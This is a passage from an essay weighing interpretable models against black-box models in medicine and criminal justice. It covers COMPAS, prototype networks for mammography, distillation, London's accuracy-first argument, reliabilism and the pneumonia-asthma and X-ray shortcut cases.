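3. The person has more than three past offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. It uses three facts about a person, and anybody can apply it in a few seconds.

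"Equally accurate" here means only that the rule list and COMPAS correctly predicted whether a person would be rearrested for about the same share of people in Broward County, after the researchers chose a cut-off to convert COMPAS scores into yes-or-no predictions. Two models can be right equally often and still flag different people. The rule list also had an advantage because the program learned it from Broward County's records, while Northpointe developed COMPAS for use in many places.

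Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that COMPAS correctly predicted whether people would be rearrested within two years about 65% of the time. A formula using only age and the number of past convictions was right about 67% of the time on the same data, and a more flexible model with seven inputs did no better. None of the three was very accurate, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time.

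The case is strong evidence that courts gained no accuracy from this particular black box. That result is also expected when the outcome is so noisy, and it is much weaker evidence about data with more predictive patterns.

### Images

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that shuffling a table's columns loses no information. They think this is why models that treat each column separately remain competitive on tables. But shuffling an image's pixels destroys the image. A single pixel's brightness means nothing by itself, so an additive model with a curve for each pixel would have thousands of uninformative curves. Decision trees have the same problem because each split tests only one input.

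Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but she argues that designers can still build "some forms of interpretability" into a network without losing accuracy. The main example is the prototype network, which classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images.

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), Rudin among them, built one for mammograms in *A case-based interpretable deep learning model*. It examines a lump that a radiologist has already located, and concentrates on the lump's margin, or edge. A smooth, well-defined margin suggests a harmless lump, while a spiculated one, with spikes radiating outwards, suggests cancer. The network works in five steps:

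1. A stack of ordinary neural-network layers converts the image into a grid, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch.
2. The network compares every patch with a set of stored prototypes. Each prototype is a patch from a training image that shows one type of margin.
3. For each prototype, it calculates a similarity score from the patches that match best.
4. It multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up, which gives a score for each type of margin.
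5. It combines the margin scores in the same way into a risk that the lump is malignant.

The radiologist can see which part of the lump the network matched to an old case, which case it was, and how much the match contributed to the prediction. The researchers also trained the network on some images where radiologists had marked the relevant area, and penalised it for relying on anything outside that area. This discouraged it from using healthy tissue or accidental features of the image.

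Barnett and colleagues observed no loss of accuracy in classifying margins compared with a black-box network trained on the same images. This is encouraging, but their data set was small. Other groups have trained mammography networks on hundreds of thousands of examinations, and the comparison doesn't show how the interpretable model would perform against the best of these. Equal accuracy in classifying margins also doesn't establish equal accuracy in detecting cancer.

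"Interpretable" no longer means what it did earlier, as Grote and Buchholz acknowledged about this network. Elsewhere they draw on the philosopher Tim Räz, who separates two established ways for a model to be interpretable. A linear model is interpretable because its formula is simple, and a tree because it divides the cases into simple regions. The prototype network as a whole has neither property. Its last two steps are simple sums, but they start from similarity scores, and the layers that produce those scores are as opaque as in any other network. A radiologist can see that the network scored two patches as similar, and can disagree, but can't tell whether the score came from the spikes or from the film's contrast.

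People can follow the whole calculation in the recidivism model, but only the end of it in the mammography model. Finding no accuracy gap on images is therefore a different result from finding none on tables. Even so, a radiologist may find a partial explanation much more useful than a bare percentage.

### Free text and open-ended questions

Language has the same problem as images, since the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. An additive model can sort documents by giving each word a weight, which works well for simple tasks such as filtering spam. But in a medical note, a positive weight on "pneumonia" would push the prediction the wrong way if the doctor had written "no evidence of pneumonia". Adding a term for the pair "no" and "pneumonia" would fix that case but fail on "no doubt this is pneumonia".

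Interpretable models are even less able to handle open-ended medical questions. A points score or a tree can only produce outputs fixed in advance, so it can't answer a patient who describes three vague symptoms and asks what to do. Current language models can, and there is no interpretable model to compare them with. The loss therefore can't be measured as a difference in accuracy, because requiring interpretability for this kind of task means giving up effectively the whole ability. Some researchers are trying to build language models that are interpretable by design, but these are still large neural networks, and a reader could follow at most some of their steps, as with the prototype network.

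A hospital could use a language model to extract facts from the notes into a table, such as whether the patient has a fever, and then use a points score to calculate the patient's risk from the table. Staff could follow the scoring completely and check the facts against the notes. The language model would remain a black box, and the score would use only the facts in the table.

### Distilling a black box into a simple model

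Another way to reduce the gap is distillation, which trains a simple model on a black box's predictions, either alone or together with the original outcomes. Suppose a patient had a 30% risk of deteriorating and did deteriorate. The record shows only the deterioration, but a good black box might predict 30%, which is more useful for training the simple model. Distillation differs from a post-hoc explanation because the hospital then uses the simple model to make the predictions. Where the simple model disagrees with the black box, it may be less accurate, but the account of how it made the prediction is still true.

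Eisenberg and colleagues recently proposed a method that first fits one linear formula to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole data set. For each new case, it uses TabICLv2's internal representation to find the 400 most similar training cases, then fits a second linear formula to the first one's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two formulas, so anyone can see how much each input added or subtracted. Across 386 tests, the method was only 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them.

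Most of that success depends on the local corrections, which people can't follow. On ten of the data sets, the single formula for all cases was right 76.1% of the time, and the corrections raised this to 89.9%. With the corrections, every patient gets a different formula, shaped by past patients that the black box selects. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that an input with a weight of zero may still have affected the prediction by influencing which similar cases were chosen. A doctor who saw a weight of zero for blood pressure could therefore wrongly conclude that it had played no part.

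In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) transfer less from the black box and keep the final model more readable. They fit TabPFN to the data and use a separate method to find which combinations of inputs most affect its predictions. They then add the top few combinations to an ordinary explainable boosting machine and train it on the real outcomes. The finished model makes predictions without TabPFN.

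With four such combinations, the boosting machine had an average rank of 2.26 among six models on a collection of regression data sets, where 1 would mean it was always best. XGBoost averaged 3.30 and TabPFN 1.63, so the interpretable model generally beat boosted trees but lost to TabPFN, which had guided its construction. The data sets were small, with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten inputs, and ranks don't measure the size of the gaps between models. Some of the combinations can also involve three inputs, which are harder to draw than a curve or a grid. Even so, this is probably the more promising kind of distillation for a hospital that wants its staff to be able to read the whole model.

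### What the comparisons leave out

Results depend heavily on who runs the comparison. Doohan and colleagues estimated that differences between papers accounted for at least three quarters of the variation in results on every measure they analysed, and 97% for AUC, after allowing for the field, the year and the size of the data. They suspect that unreported choices, such as how carefully each team tuned its models, explain part of this.

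Another example is KernelICL, which predicts by taking a weighted average of past outcomes and shows the weights. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), the paper that introduced it, reports an accuracy of 82.9% on 55 data sets, against 83.3% for the best version of the foundation model behind it. When Eisenberg and colleagues tested KernelICL against a newer version of that foundation model, it was between 0.5 and 4.6 points behind, depending on the collection of data sets. Both the foundation model and the data sets differed between the two tests, so the larger gap doesn't prove that KernelICL's developers favoured their own method, but a developer's claim of a "negligible" loss of accuracy deserves some caution.

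Even in careful benchmarks, results depend on how much work goes into each model. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including the explainable boosting machine, for which it used tuning settings from that model's developers. The top three models finished ahead of CatBoost, which came fourth, only because of a final step that combines many tuned versions of the same model. A hospital with one analyst and a deadline may not match benchmark accuracy with either an interpretable model or a less interpretable one.

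Benchmarks also compare models on fixed inputs. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no feature engineering (building better inputs from the raw data) and that it could change the ranking. It might well help simple models more. When a prediction depends on how fast a patient's blood pressure is falling, a flexible model can work that out from separate readings, while a points score needs somebody to add a column for it. Eisenberg and colleagues gave every model at most 1,600 training cases, so their figures describe small data sets, and a hospital with 100,000 records might find a different gap.

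Finally, the test cases in these benchmarks usually resemble the training cases more closely than a hospital's future patients will. Erickson and colleagues kept 51 of the 1,053 data sets they considered, and one requirement was that a random split into training and test cases suited the task. That excludes data that change over time and data in which the model must work for a new group of people, both of which a hospital faces. A gap of 3.5 points under random splitting could shrink if the black box relies on patterns that hold only in last year's data, or grow if the simple model's few inputs are the ones that change. Billa and colleagues tested models on data that differed from the training data, but they compared only interpretable methods, so their results don't show whether the gap would shrink or grow.

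## The argument that accuracy should come first

If the hospital chose the points score over the black box, it would accept 34 more wrong predictions per 1,000 patients. Some of those errors could delay treatment, so choosing a model that staff can read might harm patients. The philosopher Alex John London centred a 2019 argument on this risk, and many people who think medical AI can remain opaque have followed him. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question. It found no consensus and no trend over time, but London had become the figurehead of the side that accepts opaque models.

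### London's argument

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
2. Theories that explain treatments have often been wrong, and patients have suffered when doctors relied on them.
3. So where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful tests of whether something works are better grounds for a decision than an explanation of why it should work.
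4. A less accurate model harms patients, because it leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
5. So nobody should prefer a less accurate model for its simplicity without concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will make up for the harm.

London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models "is simply a lethal prejudice". He objects to a rule that would favour simple models throughout medicine without checking how much accuracy is lost. The hospital could therefore choose the points score without contradicting him if it showed that nurses using the score catch enough faulty readings to make up for its 34 extra errors.

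London also limits the argument to fields where people know little about causes. Engineers who design bridges understand the relevant causes well, so he thinks it reasonable to expect them to explain their decisions. He requires more than a good benchmark score before he supports using a black box. He wants developers to test the model on several data sets, then compare it with usual care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

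### Incomplete knowledge and false theories

The first premise is hard to dispute as a description of medicine. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, object that the fact that doctors now accept unexplained treatments doesn't make this desirable. London could agree and still put accuracy first, because a hospital has to choose a model before anyone finishes the research.

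A more serious problem is that the premise concerns ignorance about the body, while interpretability concerns the model's calculation. A person can see how a score combines its inputs without understanding how lithium works. In *Machine learning in medicine*, a direct reply to London, Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) recall a model that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background. Anyone who could see what the model was doing would recognise the mistake without knowing any biology. Tests on photographs of wolves without snow would also reveal it, but only if somebody thought to include them. London's answer to such cases, including a well-known pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk, is to validate each use of a model separately.

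Past medical mistakes support the second premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. Another mistaken theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. Researchers also stopped a trial of beta-carotene and retinol early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed cancer and died more often than those who didn't.

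These cases show that an explanation can't replace a test, but it may still be worth having alongside one. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between the two a false dichotomy. The hospital can test both of its models and still value being able to read one. London's argument matters when the black box does better in the tests. The hospital then needs a reason to use the points score anyway, and it isn't enough that the score makes medical sense, because radical mastectomy did too.

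Both sides cite the failure rate of new drugs. London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, which he takes as a sign that the theories behind them are unreliable. Cinà and colleagues instead argue that because few drugs succeed and trials are slow and expensive, developers should use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before testing them on patients. That would probably save money, but judging plausibility relies on the same medical theories London distrusts, and screening could eliminate a model that had found something real and surprising.

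### Whether a model is like a drug

London's examples suggest that if doctors can prescribe a drug nobody can explain, they can also use a model nobody can explain, provided each has passed good trials. But every patient in a drug trial gets the same substance, while a model gives different advice for different patients. A trial of a model therefore tests the policy of showing doctors its advice, and can't establish that each piece of advice is right. London's argument still holds if we replace the drug with a blood test, which is a better comparison because its result also varies from patient to patient and doctors judge it by its error rates.

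The objection that a model's results don't transfer as well as a drug's is harder to answer. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, Grote describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that beat expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting, which wouldn't affect a pill, made many of the photographs ungradable. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the algorithm and its training data, and that open documentation of the model's development would expose them. But documentation is unlikely to mention the lighting in a clinic the developers never visited, so the clinic would need to test the model locally. It would need to test an interpretable model too, because that model couldn't grade dark photographs either.

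Models can also go out of date. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A hospital can prevent this by freezing its model, but the model may then become wrong as conditions change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly treats patients from one postcode as more likely to have severe cancer, because of a toxic factory nearby. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the model may still count it, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. This error can't be seen in the hospital's records, because nobody can observe what a removed tumour would have done. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials could detect it. A points score that included postcode would go out of date in the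 same way, but a doctor reading it could see the extra points and remember that the factory had closed.

Yoon and colleagues add that a drug never replaces the doctor, whereas some models nearly do, such as a smartphone app that screens for diabetic eye disease where specialists are scarce. Cinà and colleagues think the drug comparison is misguided because medicine already treats complex tools differently. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, for example, because somebody has to know how the machines can fail.

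Blackman and Veerapen, who side with London, accept a similar point about MRI scanners, since the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They prefer to compare black boxes with clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. This comparison is weaker than they suggest, because a doctor can read a guideline and notice that its reasons don't apply to her patient. The poor evidence behind many guidelines is also not a good standard to aim for.

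The drug analogy therefore supports only the conclusion that not knowing how something works isn't enough reason to refuse it. It doesn't show that one successful trial is enough evidence to use a model in every hospital and every year, and London doesn't claim that it does.

### Whether validation covers the patient at hand

Chan argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that opaque models compromise physicians' care for their patients, and also rejects the comparison with lithium. Chan's objection, which Blackman and Veerapen quote, is that a doctor knows which factors she weighed in prescribing lithium, so she can withhold it from a patient whose age or ethnicity was barely represented in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can make the same check with a black box by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. That works if the developer has published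 the relevant facts about those people.

Even then, a model's overall accuracy can hide a group for whom it works badly. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients in the hospital are on dialysis:

| Patients | Number | Black box right | Points score right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On dialysis | 50 | 25 (50.0%) | 40 (80.0%) |
| Not on dialysis | 950 | 816 (85.9%) | 767 (80.7%) |
| All | 1,000 | 841 (84.1%) | 807 (80.7%) |

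The black box is better overall, but a doctor with a dialysis patient should use the points score. The hospital can find this out by measuring accuracy separately for dialysis patients, without knowing how the black box works. With 50 such patients, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so an accuracy of 50% would stand out, but with only five the check would show almost nothing. The hospital also has to think of checking that group, and a pregnant dialysis patient recovering from surgery may resemble nobody in the test data.

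London proposes restricting each model to the uses for which developers have validated it, much as regulators specify the conditions a drug may treat. This is sensible, but the hospital will need another method for patients outside those uses. An interpretable model might help with some of them. A doctor could notice, for example, that the points score treats low urine output as a danger sign, even though it means little in a patient whose kidneys have already failed. This lets doctors use medical knowledge where data are lacking. It offers no guarantee, because Blackman and Veerapen are right that an explanation can seem rational when the prediction is wrong.

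Validation may also leave out an explanation the patient needs. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) contrasts the "Validation View", that proper testing is enough to justify using a model's output, with the "Explanation View", that the doctor also needs to know why the model produced it. Holm accepts that testing may be enough for some decisions, but he thinks it isn't when doctor and patient decide together. In an example he borrows, an opaque model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the model is very accurate, but not why it ranks this treatment above the others.

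Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, would attribute part of this problem to the lack of choice. They suggest that a system should list several suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each. That would give the woman much of what she needs, but she would also need to know which outcomes the ranking is based on. A ranking based only on length of life leaves out anything else she values. The developer can tell her what the ranking is based on without explaining the calculation, so stating clearly what the model predicts could meet much of Holm's requirement.

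### How much harm a less accurate model does

London's fourth premise applies only if choosing an interpretable model means losing accuracy. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that requiring explanations has a "non-negative performance cost", because restricting the choice of models can never improve the best one available. The loss can be zero, and was roughly zero with COMPAS, but a hospital that could use a tabular foundation model may lose a few points by choosing an interpretable model instead.

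The link between errors and harm is also less certain than the premise implies. A model with fewer errors can still miss more sick patients, and staff may not act on better predictions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a trial in which a model detected more cardiac arrests in emergency calls than dispatchers did, but didn't significantly increase the number that dispatchers identified. London's demand for trials that measure patients' outcomes guards against both problems, but by the same standard he can't infer harm from a difference in accuracy alone.

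### Reliabilism

The third premise fits reliabilism, the view in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can explain the process. For example, people were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone understood the eye. *Grounds for trust* (2019) developed a version for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medicine. In their example, a black box called dose-AI calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in trusting a particular dose because dose-AI is usually right, even though nobody can follow its calculation.

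Durán and Jongsma also argue that making a black box transparent only moves the problem. If a second program explains the first, staff need a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a points score, which doesn't need a second program to explain it. Their main objection to models that are interpretable from the start is that building them might defeat the purpose of using AI. For tables of patient data, such models usually lose too little accuracy for that to happen.

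Staff also need grounds for thinking that dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four from the earlier work:

- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and real data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model
- the record of successes and failures of the methods used to build it
- the judgement of experts

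In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) regroups these "reliability indicators" under three headings: technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. He insists that accuracy alone is not enough, using the example of a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photographs. The network had an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that nobody would be justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis, because what counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network does not take into account. Computational reliabilism is therefore more demanding than the view that accuracy comes first, but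 it is also vaguer, because Durán offers no general way to weigh the indicators against each other. He also admits that the chapter does not identify them precisely enough for specific cases.

Durán also accepts that a system may be reliable only in some places. His example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which he describes as successful in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, however, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. Disagreeing with local doctors doesn't prove the system was wrong, and Durán mentions reports that many claims made for it were exaggerated.

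The main difficulty with reliabilism arises when a doctor disagrees with a reliable model. Suppose the hospital's doctors and its black box disagree about 201 of every 1,000 patients. The black box's lead of 81 patients must come from these cases, so it is right in 141 of them and the doctors in 60. Its accuracy is 84.1% overall but only about 70% when a doctor disagrees with it. A doctor who knows nothing else should still defer every time. But deferring will make the doctors wrong about 60 patients they had judged correctly, and they can't tell from the model's record which patients those are.

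*The Deception of Certainty* presents such conflicts as a worst case for a doctor who can't check the model's answer. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* points out that professional guidance also holds clinicians accountable for decisions made with AI, even when they can't realistically question its output.

Durán and Jongsma partly anticipate this. They say that a justified belief in the model's result is necessary for acting on it, but not sufficient. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby may develop sepsis, two doctors may both accept the prediction, but one may give antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. This explains how doctors can act differently on a result they trust, but not how they should decide whether to trust a particular result.

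*Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) adds that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good. This is a significant concession, because a doctor can't make these judgments from the model's track record alone. She needs her own knowledge of the case, and perhaps some knowledge of what the model used.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply reliabilism to the doctor and the model together. On their account, a patient or regulator is justified in accepting a joint decision if the whole process that produced it is reliable. This seems right for outsiders. But Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that the person making the decision can't tell from measures of past performance whether to rely on the model or on herself in the present case.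 Experiments are needed to find out whether an interpretable model would help her to tell.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Lipton observed that doctors are opaque too, and one researcher quoted in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* called clinicians "black boxes too". Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argued that, because human decision-making is opaque, demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people is a double standard. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli and colleagues reject two assumptions: that AI must meet higher standards than human decision-makers, and that human decisions can be inspected effectively.

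Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard can be justified, because in some situations algorithms should be more transparent than people. Several differences could support this. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts that human expertise is opaque, but argues that a colleague differs from a deployed model, partly because people can question the colleague and hold her to account. A faulty model can also harm more people than a doctor with a bad habit, because it can repeat its mistake in every hospital that buys it. Véliz and colleagues observe that how algorithms work depends on us. A developer can often choose a readable model, whereas nobody can redesign a doctor's brain to make it readable.

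These are good reasons to ask more of machines, but the extra requirement needn't be interpretability. Scale is at least as good a reason for stricter testing, which is easier with software. A hospital can run a model on 100,000 old cases in an afternoon, more than any doctor could work through. London similarly argues that people can evaluate and improve explicit computer systems more readily than the "neural networks inside the heads of expert clinicians". The double standard is most convincing when the interpretable model is about as accurate, because requiring transparency then does patients almost no harm. When the interpretable model is much less accurate, patients would be exposed to more errors because of a requirement that their doctors don't meet either.

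Yoon and colleagues defend interpretability on grounds of accountability. They imagine a well-validated model that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. The doctor seems more to blame if she understood the model's faulty reasoning and followed it anyway than if the model was opaque to her. They are right that interpretability affects accountability, but the patient is equally ill either way. Interpretability would have helped the patient only if the doctor had used her understanding to overrule the model.

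### Hinton's surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued for accuracy by asking people to imagine they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate. Would they want the AI surgeon to be illegal? Banning it would mean 10 fewer cures per 100 patients, and it is hard to see how an explanation could be worth that much. The question is a good reply to people who would ban black boxes from medicine altogether.

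Hinton's question leaves out most of what makes real choices difficult, starting with where the 90% comes from. Suppose the human surgeon cures 96% of early cancers and 64% of late ones, and half her patients have early cancers. Her cure rate is 80%. The AI cures 94% of early cancers and 62% of late ones, but seven-eighths of its patients have early cancers, so its cure rate is 90%. The human is better at treating both early and late cancers, yet Hinton's figures favour the AI. A randomised trial, the kind of evidence London asks for, would correct this, but Hinton assumes that somebody already has such evidence.

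The question also offers no interpretable AI surgeon. If one cured 89% of patients, deciding not to ban the black box wouldn't settle which machine a hospital should buy. Finally, Hinton's AI surgeon acts alone. If it were instead an adviser with a 90% success rate, a human surgeon would decide when to follow it, and no one could tell from that rate how well the two would do together.

### What the public prefers

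Members of the public seem to share Hinton's intuition about medicine. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries in the UK to choose between AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy in the healthcare scenarios but gave explainability equal or greater weight in the others. Blackman and Veerapen cite this work as evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones, but the results outside healthcare show that this claim is too general.

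Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in a series of survey experiments. People valued interpretability, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but in those same conditions they put accuracy first when they had to choose between the two. Asking people only whether they want AI to be interpretable will therefore show strong support, but reveal little about what they would give up for it.

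People who work with diagnostic AI have more varied views. One person interviewed for *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of rare-disease diagnosis, would trust AI if a good randomised trial supported it, just as they would a new heart drug. Others wanted to know how the algorithms worked. The clinicians in *Stakeholder perspectives* considered explanations particularly important when the AI disagreed with them, which is also when a model's track record is least useful to them.

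Public preferences matter when deciding how much accuracy a health service should give up for interpretability, because that is partly a moral choice and patients bear the consequences. They also give regulators a reason not to assume that patients would always want an explanation at the expense of accuracy. But they can't show that a particular hospital has to choose between the two, since the researchers built the trade-off into the question. They also can't show that a black box is as accurate as its developer says, or that doctors would make fewer mistakes without an explanation. And a majority's preference for accuracy in a hospital doesn't settle what a defendant should be able to demand in court, where the jurors' answers suggest that people may want something different.

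## The argument for keeping models interpretable

An accuracy test compares a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so a model can pass it while being right for a bad reason or answering the wrong question. The best-known argument for interpretable models is that someone who can read the model may notice such problems. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations are unreliable, and that interpretable models are usually accurate enough to make them unnecessary. Other writers argue that people affected by a decision deserve reasons for it and a chance to object.

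These arguments support different demands, though people often treat them as one. Finding hidden errors requires someone to read a model of the data before a hospital relies on it. Rudin's argument would limit which models anyone may use. The argument about reasons would entitle patients and defendants to reasons, and an interpretable model may not be the only way to provide them.

### How a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death

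In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Doctors would admit patients with a high predicted risk of death and send the rest home with antibiotics. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals in 23 states. They trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died, but among the roughly 30% that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died.

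*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one program learned readable rules from patient records. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rule matched the records because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

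The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still considered the networks too risky to try on real patients, so they used logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by retraining them without asthmatics. However, they worried that the networks might contain similar errors that nobody had found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, for instance, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

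Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with an additive model, a forerunner of today's explainable boosting machine. It had 46 terms for single inputs and 10 for pairs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but anyone could see this in the term's graph and then delete the term or redraw the graph. The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original researchers hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but left the question for further investigation. Another graph showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

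Measured by AUC, a readable model was almost as accurate as a less readable one, both for these patients and in a much larger study of hospital readmissions.

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
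| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The comparison does not include neural networks, but according to the summary of a later talk by Caruana, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the additive model was as accurate as the best networks the project had trained on these data. The researchers in the 1990s therefore had to choose between accuracy and readability, but better interpretable methods have since removed that trade-off, at least for this data set.

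### Whether the model was wrong or the use was

London denies that the case shows a need for interpretability. In his view the prediction was correct, and the mistake was to use it for deciding whom to admit. There are two different risks here:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient, usual care}) \qquad\qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient, sent home})$$

A model could learn only the risk on the left from the records, but the admission decision depended on the risk on the right. London points out that the risk under usual care is useful for other purposes, such as finding patients who might benefit from more aggressive treatment than usual. He therefore sees the case as support for his rule that hospitals should use a model only for purposes its developers have validated.

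He is right about what went wrong, and his rule would have protected the asthmatics, but it is much less clear how anyone could have carried out the validation. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with usual care and 25% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk matches the records. If a doctor changes this to 25%, the model becomes safer for deciding admissions but scores worse on an ordinary accuracy test, because the asthmatics in the test data also went to intensive care.

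Better data would help only to a limited extent. London suggests that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple system would learn how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. But those records would have to include enough asthmatics who didn't receive it. Cooper and colleagues noted that the ideal data would come from sending patients home or to hospital at random, which would be unethical. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), from a later part of the project, used data on 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. But doctors had chosen who went home, and any asthmatics they sent home were probably the mildest cases.

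The 1997 paper had even stated the assumption that failed, which was that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The researchers knew they were relying on this assumption, but not which patients it was false for. They could see from the asthma rule that it was false for patients with asthma, and this seems to me the strongest point against London's reading of the case.

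People can still miss errors when they read an interpretable model. The asthma pattern stood out because it showed asthma lowering the risk. If hospital care cut the risk for patients with kidney failure from 40% to 25%, the model would still show kidney failure as dangerous. Doctors would find that graph sensible, even though it badly understated the danger of sending these patients home. Removing a suspicious input may not fix the problem either. Caruana and colleagues warn that dropping an input and retraining the model changes the other graphs, so a related input such as wheezing could take over part of the asthma effect.

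In a set of slides, Caruana (2017) concluded that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, isn't safe until a human expert can understand and edit it. The pneumonia case doesn't quite establish that, because the researchers found the asthma pattern in the rules and inferred, without looking inside the neural networks, that the networks must have learned it too. A hospital could do the same today by fitting an additive model to its records, looking for suspicious patterns, correcting the data and then training a black box. It would probably catch another pattern like the asthma one, but it would miss any that only the black box could represent.

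### Shortcuts in X-ray images

In shortcut learning, a model predicts well by using a cue unrelated to what it is meant to detect. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of neural networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Many of the networks were accurate on test images but relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. This can work when a network's images of infected and uninfected people come from different places, because the network then only has to recognise where an image was taken.

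Testing at other hospitals would have revealed much of this, and DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks failed on images from new hospitals. They also warned that such tests aren't sufficient, because a shortcut may also work at the new hospital. If staff everywhere X-ray the sickest patients in bed, for example, a network that relies on posture could pass the test at every hospital.

Testing the model at other hospitals would not have caught the asthma error. The data already came from 78 hospitals, and results from any other hospital that sent asthmatics to intensive care would have shown the same pattern and made the model look safer.

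Grote thinks that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. Developers could instead train on larger and more varied data, or remove the misleading cues before training. But he doubts that either would be enough alone, since medical data sets tend to be small and there are too many possible cues to remove. There is also no fully readable model for images, and DeGrave and colleagues found the shortcuts by applying post-hoc methods to black boxes.

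### How post-hoc explanations work

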